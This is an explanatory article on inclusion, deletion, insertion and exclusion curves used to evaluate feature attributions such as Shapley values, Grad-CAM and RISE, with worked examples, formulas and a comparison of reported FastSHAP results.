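# Inclusion and deletion curves for evaluating feature attributions

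## Feature attributions and how their rankings are tested

Researchers use inclusion and deletion curves to check feature attributions, which are explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions. An attribution gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its importance to one prediction, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. To draw an inclusion curve, an evaluator reveals the features to the model, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how well the model does at each step. To draw a deletion curve, the evaluator starts with the whole input and removes the features in the same order, again recording how well the model does. Evaluators use the area under the curve to grade the method that produced the attribution. Researchers who propose a new attribution method often report these areas as evidence that it beats older ones.

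### A classifier, an input and an attribution

Write the classifier as a function $f$. It takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a score for a class, often a probability. Suppose the input is a film review of three words, "boring and slow", so that $d = 3$, and that $f$ puts the probability that the review is negative at 0.9. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Asking what "slow" contributed means asking what $f$ would have returned without it, and most classifiers cannot run on an input with a gap. A baseline is the value that stands in for a missing feature: a blank for a word, say, or a black or blurred patch for part of a photograph. With blanks as the baseline, the classifier returns these values:

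| Words shown | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none, or "and" | 0.5 |
| "slow", with or without "and" | 0.7 |
| "boring", with or without "and" | 0.8 |
| "boring" and "slow", with or without "and" | 0.9 |

A feature attribution for this prediction is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3)$ with one score per word. The scores apply only to this review, and "slow" could get a very different score in "slow to start, then superb". Scores often have a sign. For example, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explain a network's prediction that a sample of concrete will be weak. Low cement content and a young age count towards weakness, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them.

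### The Shapley value

One widely used way to compute the scores comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players; here the players are features and the winnings are the prediction. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

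$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. The formula therefore averages this change over all possible orders.

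In the review, "boring" adds 0.3 if it arrives before "slow" and 0.2 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25. By the same reckoning "slow" gets 0.15, and "and", which never changes anything, gets 0. The three scores add up to 0.4, which is exactly the distance from the all-blank prediction of 0.5 to the full prediction of 0.9. They have to. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four conditions that single out the Shapley value:

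- the scores add up to the total;
- interchangeable features get equal scores;
- a feature that never changes the output gets zero;
- the scores are linear in $v$.

No other rule satisfies all four. But the conditions don't specify $v$, so they don't determine what counts as a missing feature.

The formula also takes a lot of computation because it runs over every subset of the features. Three words have 8 subsets, and 20 features have more than a million. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 if each pixel counts as a feature. Most practical methods approximate the Shapley value or compute something else.

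### Six attribution methods

Six methods turn up again and again when researchers compare attributions:

- Gradient saliency scores a feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it, that is, by how strongly a tiny change in the feature would move the output.
- Integrated gradients averages that derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value.
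- Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score, into a coarse heatmap.
- LIME perturbs the input at random, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, whose coefficients become the scores.
- SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented, gives each feature its Shapley value, which in practice usually means an estimate from a sample of subsets.
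- RISE hides random parts of an image many times over and scores a pixel by the average class probability when that pixel stays visible.

These methods can disagree badly, even on a function with a single feature. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0. The output is 0.993 higher than at the baseline, entirely because of that feature. But the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, with a derivative of about 0.034, so gradient saliency makes the feature look nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients also includes the steep part of the curve and returns the full 0.993. Disagreement is also common on realistic tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

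### Why there is no answer key

There is usually no correct attribution against which to settle such disagreements. The simplest reason, which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) give in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, is that anyone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

A deeper difficulty is that one prediction can have several defensible attributions. Sarpong and Commey's example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign one half to each feature, because the product stays at zero unless both features change. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns nothing to the first feature and everything to the second. The two attributions differ only because the baselines do, and neither is wrong.

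Human judgement can mislead as a test of attributions. In image work, evaluators long compared heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that a model may rely on cues no person would mark. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, an attribution that highlights the road describes the model correctly but scores lower because it extends outside the box. A heatmap that neatly outlines the object can also explain very little. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit does not show what separates it from an 8 or a 9, because much of the evidence is in the empty space on the left, where those digits would have a stroke.

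Researchers can avoid the problem in a few special cases. Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, exactly four of which carried information, so they knew the right ranking in advance. Others plant a telltale word in the training texts, confirm that the model has come to depend on it, and check whether the attribution identifies it. For small tables, researchers can compute Shapley values almost exactly. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) did this on data with 12 to 96 features to check its faster approximation. This check shows how well a method approximates the Shapley value, but not whether the Shapley value was the right thing to compute, and Jethani and colleagues found it infeasible for images.

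### Faithfulness

Researchers instead ask for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on a given input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it in essentially these words. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would have expected. If a classifier identifies cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful attribution highlights the grass, which a developer needs to see to find the cause of an error.

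Shanklin and colleagues argue that the definition is incomplete because a list of scores can be interpreted in several ways. One can read it as a forecast of how far the output will move when each feature changes, as a ranking of the features, or, taking only the top few entries, as a set of features that matter. Each reading requires a different test, and an attribution can pass one and fail another.

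Inclusion and deletion curves test the order of the scores and ignore their sizes, so the attributions (0.25, 0, 0.15) and (90, −4, 0.1) for "boring and slow" produce identical curves. A method that gets every magnitude wrong is not penalised if the order is right. Explanation infidelity, another measure that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, does use the sizes. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs.

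### The idea behind the curves

If a ranking is right, showing the model only the top features should restore the prediction, and removing them should lower it. In the review, the Shapley values rank "boring" first, "slow" second and "and" last. Revealing the words in that order takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, while the reverse order gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Removing the words from the top of the ranking gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, while removing them from the bottom gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. In each test, every ranking has the same first and last values, so rankings differ only in the values between, which the area under the curve summarizes as a single number.

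The inclusion test checks whether the top features are enough to support the prediction, while the deletion test checks whether the prediction depends on them. If a review calls a film boring twice, either mention could be enough to support a negative prediction, but deleting just one could leave the prediction unchanged because the other would remain.

The test is appealing partly because it needs no human annotation and no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. The altered inputs also cause the test's main problem. A review with blanks or a photograph with holes may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may then fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing part was important.

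### From pixel flipping to inclusion AUC

Researchers developed the test alongside attribution methods for deep networks. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes a network's output score backwards through the layers to individual pixels. The paper also introduced what researchers now call pixel flipping, which switches pixels of a black-and-white image to the opposite value in order of relevance and tracks the classifier's score.

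Samek and colleagues, a group that overlapped heavily with the first, extended the procedure to colour photographs in the same year and called it region perturbation. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, until they had replaced 100 patches, about 16% of the image. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the model's output across the removal steps. They compared three attribution methods with a random ordering on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP did best on all three. Gradient saliency did worse than the random ordering on one of them, a collection of scenes that differed from the photographs used to train the classifier. The comparison with a random ordering has been a lasting contribution because an area is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would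 score.

In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues gave the procedure its most familiar form. They called the removal test deletion, added the opposite test, insertion, and scored each by the area under the probability curve. They too introduced their own method, RISE, which matched or beat competing methods on the new measures. Readers of such results should bear in mind that a metric and a method that scores well on it often come from the same paper.

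Hooker and colleagues questioned the whole approach in the same year. To avoid testing a model on images unlike those it was trained on, they proposed remove-and-retrain, which trains a new model on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. Under this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ordering.

The name inclusion AUC (area under the curve) comes from Jethani and colleagues, who built on both proposals in 2021. Petsiuk and colleagues had followed the probability of one class for one image. Jethani and colleagues instead took 1,000 images and recorded how often the prediction from a partial image agreed with the original model's prediction from the whole one. Insertion and deletion curves thus follow the score of one class for one input, while inclusion and exclusion curves follow a measure of performance, usually over a test set.

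The curves remain standard in 2026. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) describe them as a common way to assess faithfulness, and train a network to produce attributions that directly maximise the area under the insertion curve. Shanklin and colleagues include AOPC and insertion AUC among the eight prominent measures they analyse.

The tests are also used on data other than photographs. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies them to 30 sales series, again with a random ordering for comparison, and *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies them to electrical signals. Conventions vary between studies. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of language models,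 removes or adds 5% of the text at a time and tracks the probability that the model's answer flips instead of the probability of the answer, so a high area is good for deletion and bad for insertion, the reverse of the usual reading.

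## How an inclusion curve is built and summarised

To draw an inclusion curve, an evaluator needs a trained model, a set of test inputs, an attribution for each input, and some way of running the model when features are missing. The procedure has six steps:

1. Rank the features of each test input by their attribution scores, highest first.
2. Choose a percentage $n$ and keep the top $n$% of the features of every input.
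3. Mask the rest, which means replacing them with a baseline or with a special mask value.
4. Run the model on all the masked inputs and measure its performance over the whole test set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a grid of values of $n$ from 0 to 100, and plot performance against $n$.
6. Compute the area under the plot with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them.

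An attribution method ranks the features of each input separately. At $n = 10$, the included features may show a dog's ear in one photograph and a patch of road in the next, so a point on the curve describes the method's top-ranked features across the test set, not the importance of any one feature.

### An example by hand

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on one input, with the model's output standing in for its performance. Let

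$$f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4,$$

with the input $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of 0 for every feature. The model is linear, so each feature adds its own coefficient to the output whatever else is present. Its Shapley value is therefore its coefficient, and the ranking is 4, 2, 1, 3.

Revealing the features in that order takes the output through 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These five points divide the horizontal axis into four strips, each a quarter wide. The trapezoid rule multiplies the width of each strip by the average of the heights at its two sides:

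$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.2 + 0.55 + 0.8 + 0.95) = 0.625.$$

| Order | 0 shown | 1 shown | 2 shown | 3 shown | 4 shown | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.600 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.500 |

The last row is the expected score of a random ordering. Across the 24 orders, each feature is equally likely to be added at any step, so the average output after $k$ features is $k/4$ and the average curve is a straight diagonal. Every ranking of these four features scores between 0.375 and 0.625. Swapping the two most important features in the best ranking lowers its score by only 0.025.

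### The formula and the grid

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, define the inclusion AUC for a whole data distribution $F$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \text{Unif}(0,100)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim F}\Bigl[\log p_{\text{surr}}\bigl(y \mid m(x, \text{top}_n(e(x,y)))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In the formula, the attribution method $e$ gives each feature of $x$ a score. The operation $\text{top}_n$ picks the $\lceil nd/100 \rceil$ features with the highest scores, where $d$ is the number of features and the brackets mean rounding up. The function $m$ replaces all the others with a mask value that never occurs in real data. The surrogate model $p_{\text{surr}}$, trained on randomly masked inputs to predict from any subset of features, then assigns a probability to the label $y$, and the formula takes the logarithm of that probability. The inner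 expectation averages over the data and the outer one over $n$. An average over $n$ can replace an area because the area under a curve equals its average height when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

In their experiments, Jethani and colleagues approximated the outer average by measuring performance at 13 values of $n$ and applying the trapezoid rule. The values were spaced more closely near the two ends: 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50, 75, 85, 90, 95, 99 and 100%. This spacing helps to capture any sharp bend caused by the first or last few features. But the trapezoid rule weights each interior point by half the distance between its neighbours, so closely spaced points get little weight. The measurement at 50% has a quarter of the total weight and those at 25% and 75% have 17.5% each, so these three make up 60% of the total, while the measurement at 1% has only 2.5%. The same weighting applies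 to single inputs. Shanklin and colleagues write the insertion AUC as an expected class score, with the trapezoid weights as the probabilities of the sets of features shown.

Changing the grid can change the area even when the model and the ranking stay the same. In the four-feature example, the top 1% rounds up to one whole feature, so the output already reaches 0.4 at the second grid point. The 13-point grid then gives 0.68 for the best order and 0.42 for its reverse, instead of 0.625 and 0.375. The exact expectation over $n$ would be 0.75 and 0.5. The best order ranks first in all three calculations, and the effect of rounding shrinks as the number of features grows, but areas from two studies are still comparable only if the grids match.

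The curve also contains information that is lost when it is reduced to an area. Jethani and colleagues recommend reading off how much of the model's performance a given share of the features recovers. For instance, the top 10% of features might account for 90% of the model's accuracy. Someone who plans to show a doctor only the top 10% needs that figure more than the average over all percentages.

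### Signed scores, absolute scores and ties

Evaluators differ on where to rank a feature that counts strongly against a class. The formula above ranks features by signed score, which puts such a feature last. Sarpong and Commey describe ranking by magnitude, which can put it first.

Suppose a classifier returns 0.5 when both of its features are blank, feature A adds 0.1, and feature B subtracts 0.3, so the full prediction is 0.3. If features are ranked by signed score, A is revealed first and the output goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.3, with an area of 0.5. If they are ranked by absolute score, B is revealed first and the output goes from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.3, with an area of 0.3. After one step, the output is 0.1 away from the full prediction under the absolute ranking and 0.3 away under the signed ranking. Signed ranking therefore suits a test of how much the top features support a class, while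 absolute ranking suits a test of how closely they reproduce the prediction.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, pair absolute ranking with a measure of the second kind. At each step they take the distance between the full prediction and the prediction expected from the top $k$ features alone, and they add up the distances:

$$\text{AUP} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl|\,f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{top } k \text{ features of } x]\,\bigr|.$$

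They call the result the area under the prediction recovery error curve, and a lower value is better. In the four-feature example, with missing features set to zero, the order 4, 2, 1, 3 leaves errors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which sum to 1.0. The reverse order gives a sum of 2.0.

The ranking also needs a rule for breaking ties. Møller and colleagues define it with a deterministic rule but do not specify which one. The choice matters for a method such as Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero and can leave a large part of an image tied for the lowest rank. If the rule follows reading order, the top left corner of the tied region is always restored first. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several draws avoids this bias.

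### Pixels, superpixels and other units

Evaluators rarely reveal one pixel at a time. In 2023, Jethani and colleagues divided retinal photographs of 544 by 544 pixels into 32-by-32 squares, often called superpixels, which gave 289 features per image. They divided ten-second heart recordings into 125 segments of 0.08 seconds, and hospital discharge summaries into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

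One reason to use fixed grids and coarse units is that they require fewer runs of the model. With 2,500 retinal photographs and 13 grid points, evaluating one attribution method takes 32,500 runs. Revealing a single photograph pixel by pixel would take almost 296,000 runs.

Coarse units also limit what the test can detect. If one heatmap traces a thin blood vessel exactly and another covers the same square with a blur, both rank that square first and get the same score. Fine units have a drawback too, because the top tenth of a grainy heatmap may be scattered dots, which look even less like a photograph than one solid patch does.

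When methods produce scores at different resolutions, the evaluator has to convert them to a common one. In the 2021 FastSHAP study, Jethani and colleagues coarsened the gradient-based heatmaps by summing the importance within each superpixel. If the pixel scores are signed, strong positive and negative values can cancel, so that the superpixel ranks as unimportant. A poor area under the curve may therefore partly reflect the conversion rather than the method.

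### The true label or the model's prediction

The label determines both which class the attribution explains and what counts as a correct output when the evaluator measures performance.

For both purposes, the FastSHAP study used the class that the original model considered most likely. Performance then means agreement with the original model, whether or not that model is right. *OrdShap* (2025) calls this measure post-hoc accuracy. The 2023 formula instead scores the true label from the data. *OrdShap* also abbreviates insertion AUC as iAUC and inclusion AUC as incAUC, so the same abbreviation can refer to different quantities in different papers.

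The two rules give different results when the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky. An attribution scores well under the first rule if its top features make the classifier predict "husky", and under the second if they make it predict "wolf", which it doesn't do even when given the whole photograph. The first rule is therefore suited to measuring faithfulness, and the second to measuring how much information about the true label the top features carry. Also using the true label to generate the attribution can inflate the score, a problem known as label leakage.

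Neither rule fits every use. A chemist studying many molecules may want to know which parts of each one raise the probability that it stops bacteria from growing, whatever the model predicts for that molecule. This requires using the same class for every molecule. Jethani and colleagues regard the best way to evaluate such explanations as an open question.

### What to measure at each step

Accuracy is the simplest measure, and it makes the area easy to interpret. An inclusion AUC of 0.8 means that the model gave the expected label for 80% of the inputs, averaged over all percentages of features shown. But accuracy depends only on whether the expected label has the highest probability. In the review "boring and slow", either adjective alone raises the probability of "negative" above one half, to 0.8 for "boring" and 0.7 for "slow". A ranking that starts with "boring" and one that starts with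 "slow" therefore have identical accuracy curves, despite the difference in probability.

Log-likelihood, the measure in the iAUC formula, does separate them. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, so it is zero at best and has no lower limit. A probability of 0.4 for the right label contributes −0.9, and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many slightly wrong outputs.

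Interpreting the scores also requires knowing what guessing would score, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes and −1.61 for five. On the discharge summaries, the task was to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days, and the two outcomes were equally common. The methods that Jethani and colleagues tested in 2023 scored between −0.635 and −0.614 on this task when they explained the predicted class, which is only slightly better than guessing. On the heart recordings, the scores ran from −0.130 to −0.068, but only about 8% of the recordings showed the condition, so always predicting that base rate would score about −0.27. Comparing areas across datasets therefore reveals little about the attribution method.

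Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, have no upper limit either. When the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, accuracy does not change and log-likelihood hardly changes, but the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9. The area under a log-odds curve therefore gives more weight to features that make an already confident model more confident.

For classification, Kwon and Zou measure performance with the ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The inclusion AUC is therefore the area under a curve of ROC AUC values. The ROC AUC depends only on how the model orders the cases. If masking half the features halves every predicted probability, accuracy may fall sharply, but the ROC AUC does not change. With no features revealed, the model receives the same input for every case, so the curve starts at an ROC AUC of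 0.5. Computing the ROC AUC requires inputs with both outcomes, so it cannot produce a curve for a single prediction. For models that predict a quantity, Kwon and Zou use the mean squared error, so a lower curve is better.

### Models that answer in sentences

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free-form text, have no fixed list of classes. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, object to using accuracy for these models because someone has to judge whether each answer is correct. Evaluators often use a second language model for this, but it can introduce its own biases and usually marks answers only as right or wrong.

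They use perplexity instead. For a reference answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and an image $I$,

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I)\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, while a perplexity of 4 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Bousselham and colleagues replace the top-ranked pixels with the average pixel value of the dataset, going from 0% to 90% of pixels in steps of 10%. They normalise each perplexity by the perplexity on the intact image and take the area under the resulting curve from 0 to 0.9.

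Measuring perplexity reverses the usual direction of a deletion test, in which a small area under the curve is good. Perplexity rises as the model loses confidence, so a large area is good when the evaluator removes the most relevant pixels first, and a small area is good when the evaluator removes the least relevant first.

If removing pixels had no effect, the normalised perplexity would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the model BakLLaVA, the attribution method that Bousselham and colleagues propose scored 18.10, and the next best, integrated gradients, scored 13.50. But on 1,000 questions about images with the model LLaVA-1.5, all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Covering the supposedly important pixels hardly affected the model's confidence in the answers, so those scores give little reason to prefer one method to another. The model may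 have been answering largely from the wording of the questions. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also mention this tendency of vision-language models in *Saliency-R1*.

Gong and colleagues measure the log-likelihood of the model's own answer, rescaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the original image scores 100. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-likelihood, so it falls as log-likelihood rises. With log-likelihood, as is usual for these curves, a high score is good for insertion and a low score is good for deletion.

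They also report scores at 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels instead of an area, which would hide changes in how the methods rank. On OpenPSG, one of their image collections, they compared their own method with ATTN-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformer networks. With 5% of the pixels inserted, their method scored −2.71 and ATTN-LRP scored −11.77. Both scores are negative, so the top pixels made the answer less likely than a blank canvas did. At 30%, ATTN-LRP scored higher, with 39.66 against 35.87 for their method.

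In long answers, many tokens have little to do with the image. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", an example from Bousselham and colleagues, the words "the" and "is" are there mostly for grammar, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the effect of hiding the dress. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) therefore uses a log-likelihood ratio to select the tokens that depend on the image.

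### The FastSHAP evaluation

In 2021, for example, Jethani and colleagues used two image collections with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, whose small images they enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which they fine-tuned on each collection. They used 1,000 images and ranked the superpixels in a 14 by 14 grid, each 16 pixels wide. A separate evaluation model, trained to imitate the classifier on randomly masked images, made the predictions from partial images. They measured performance as how often its predictions agreed with the original classifier's. They drew an inclusion curve and an exclusion curve for each method.

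Four of the eight methods estimate Shapley values. FastSHAP trains a network to output the estimates in a single pass. KernelSHAP fits them to the model's outputs on a sample of feature subsets, with missing features set to zero, and KernelSHAP-S uses a surrogate model instead of zeros. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. Of the other four methods, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and CXPlain trains a network to produce attributions that are not Shapley values. The table gives the areas under the curves with 95% confidence intervals, where higher is better for inclusion and lower is better for exclusion.

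| Method | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | **0.42** (0.41–0.43) | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | **0.51** (0.49–0.52) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 (0.77–0.79) | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) | 0.77 (0.75–0.78) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| KernelSHAP-S | **0.86** (0.85–0.87) | 0.54 (0.52–0.55) | **0.82** (0.80–0.83) | 0.61 (0.60–0.62) |
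| Grad-CAM | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) | 0.52 (0.51–0.53) | 0.74 (0.73–0.76) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 0.55 (0.54–0.56) | 0.73 (0.71–0.74) | 0.65 (0.64–0.67) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.70 (0.69–0.71) | 0.73 (0.72–0.75) | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) | 0.65 (0.64–0.66) | 0.74 (0.73–0.75) | 0.69 (0.68–0.71) |
| CXPlain | 0.71 (0.70–0.72) | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.60 (0.58–0.61) |

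KernelSHAP-S has the best inclusion score on both datasets (0.86 on CIFAR-10), and FastSHAP has the best exclusion score on both (0.42 on CIFAR-10). Jethani and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation should do well on both tests, and that only FastSHAP excels at both. The table only partly supports the claim about FastSHAP. On CIFAR-10 inclusion, FastSHAP is well behind KernelSHAP-S and level with plain KernelSHAP, and on Imagenette exclusion, its interval overlaps Grad-CAM's.

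The split between the two leaders is odd, because both estimate Shapley values using a surrogate model to handle missing features. If both estimated the same values perfectly, their rankings and areas would match. The gap must come largely from how each method approximates the values. Jethani and colleagues found KernelSHAP-S's result on CIFAR-10 somewhat surprising, since its heatmaps looked noisy.

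Many of the smaller differences are hard to interpret. On Imagenette inclusion, five of the eight methods score between 0.72 and 0.74, with overlapping intervals. Because all the methods explained the same 1,000 images, intervals for the per-image difference between two methods would have been more informative than separate intervals for each. The table also has no random-ordering baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance an inclusion AUC of 0.72 is.

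Jethani and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the average log-odds of the predicted class instead of accuracy. The order of the methods stayed roughly the same, and KernelSHAP-S again led on inclusion for both collections. The leading method changed only on Imagenette exclusion, where Grad-CAM scored 7.77 and FastSHAP 7.98, again with overlapping intervals.

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) later used a similar test on CIFAR-10 in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*. They compared FastSHAP with their own networks, which compute Shapley values first and add them up to make the prediction. Their networks did better, which they take as evidence of more accurate Shapley values. This evidence is indirect because the curves depend on the order of the values, not their sizes.

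## How inclusion compares with insertion, deletion and exclusion

Inclusion, insertion, deletion and exclusion curves differ in whether the evaluator adds features to an empty input or removes them from a full one, and in whether the evaluator records the score of one class or the model's performance. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats insertion, deletion, word deletion and similar tests as variations of pixel flipping, because they all add or remove features in order of their importance scores. But adding and removing can favour different rankings of the same features, so an attribution method can do well on one test and badly on another.

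### The definitions side by side

As in the Shapley formula, let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output for one class when only the features in $S$ are present. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features. After $k$ steps, the insertion curve $I$ and the deletion curve $D$ have the heights

$$I(k) = v(T_k), \qquad D(k) = v(N \setminus T_k).$$

Inclusion curves use the same kind of partial input as insertion curves, and exclusion curves use the same kind as deletion curves. But inclusion and exclusion curves replace $v$ with a measure of performance, usually over a test set.

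| Name | Starting point | Order of steps | Quantity measured | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion AUC | All features missing | Add the most relevant first | Performance, often agreement with the original prediction | Higher |
| Exclusion AUC | Whole input | Remove the most relevant first | Same as inclusion | Lower |
| Insertion AUC | Baseline | Add the most relevant first | Score of one class | Higher |
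| Deletion AUC | Whole input | Remove the most relevant first | Score of one class | Lower |
| AOPC | Whole input | Remove the most relevant first | Average drop in the class score | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | Whole text | Remove the most relevant first | Average drop in the class score | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Whole text | Remove the least relevant first | Average drop in the class score | Lower |
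| ABPC | Whole input | Remove in both orders | Gap between the two removal curves | Higher |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the usual names in work on text. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, credit them to DeYoung and colleagues and define both through one average. For an order of removal $r$,

$$\text{AOPC}(r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } k \text{ features of } r)\bigr].$$

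Comprehensiveness is this average when $r$ runs from the highest score to the lowest, and sufficiency is the same average with $r$ in the reverse order. A low sufficiency score means that the top-ranked words are enough to support the prediction, so the name is easy to misread.

Samek and colleagues count the untouched image as step zero and divide by the number of steps plus one, which makes their AOPC slightly smaller. They also stop after 100 patches because they argue that the order of the irrelevant regions doesn't matter. When the evaluator removes every feature, AOPC and the deletion area give the same information about a given input and model, since AOPC measures the area above the curve and the deletion area is the area below it. They therefore rank attribution methods in the same order.

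*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the two orders of removal MIF (most important first) and LIF (least important first). It tracks accuracy and takes the area above the curve up to a chosen fraction of pixels, so its MIF curve is an exclusion curve. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists studies that replace the drop in score with a statistical distance or a rank correlation between outputs.

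### The protocol of Petsiuk and colleagues

For ImageNet photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues explain the class to which the network assigns the highest probability. In the deletion test, they set pixels to zero in order of rank, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability of that class after each step until the whole image is zero. In the insertion test, they first blur the whole image, then restore the original pixels in order of rank until the photograph is complete. In both tests, they plot the probability against the fraction of pixels changed and take the area under the curve.

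Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because adding pixels to a plain canvas can create evidence that isn't in the photograph. If the first region to appear is oval, for example, the classifier may identify it as a balloon. A blurred canvas already has roughly the right colours, so the restored regions have less sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value instead. Blurring works badly there because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse detail that survives the blur.

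The argument about false shapes is good, but the choices also rest on the resulting scores. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the blur gave every method a higher insertion score, and they describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. Neither point shows that the areas describe the model more accurately. A constant patch also has sharp edges, and if those edges disrupt the classification, the probability falls for reasons largely unrelated to what the patch covered.

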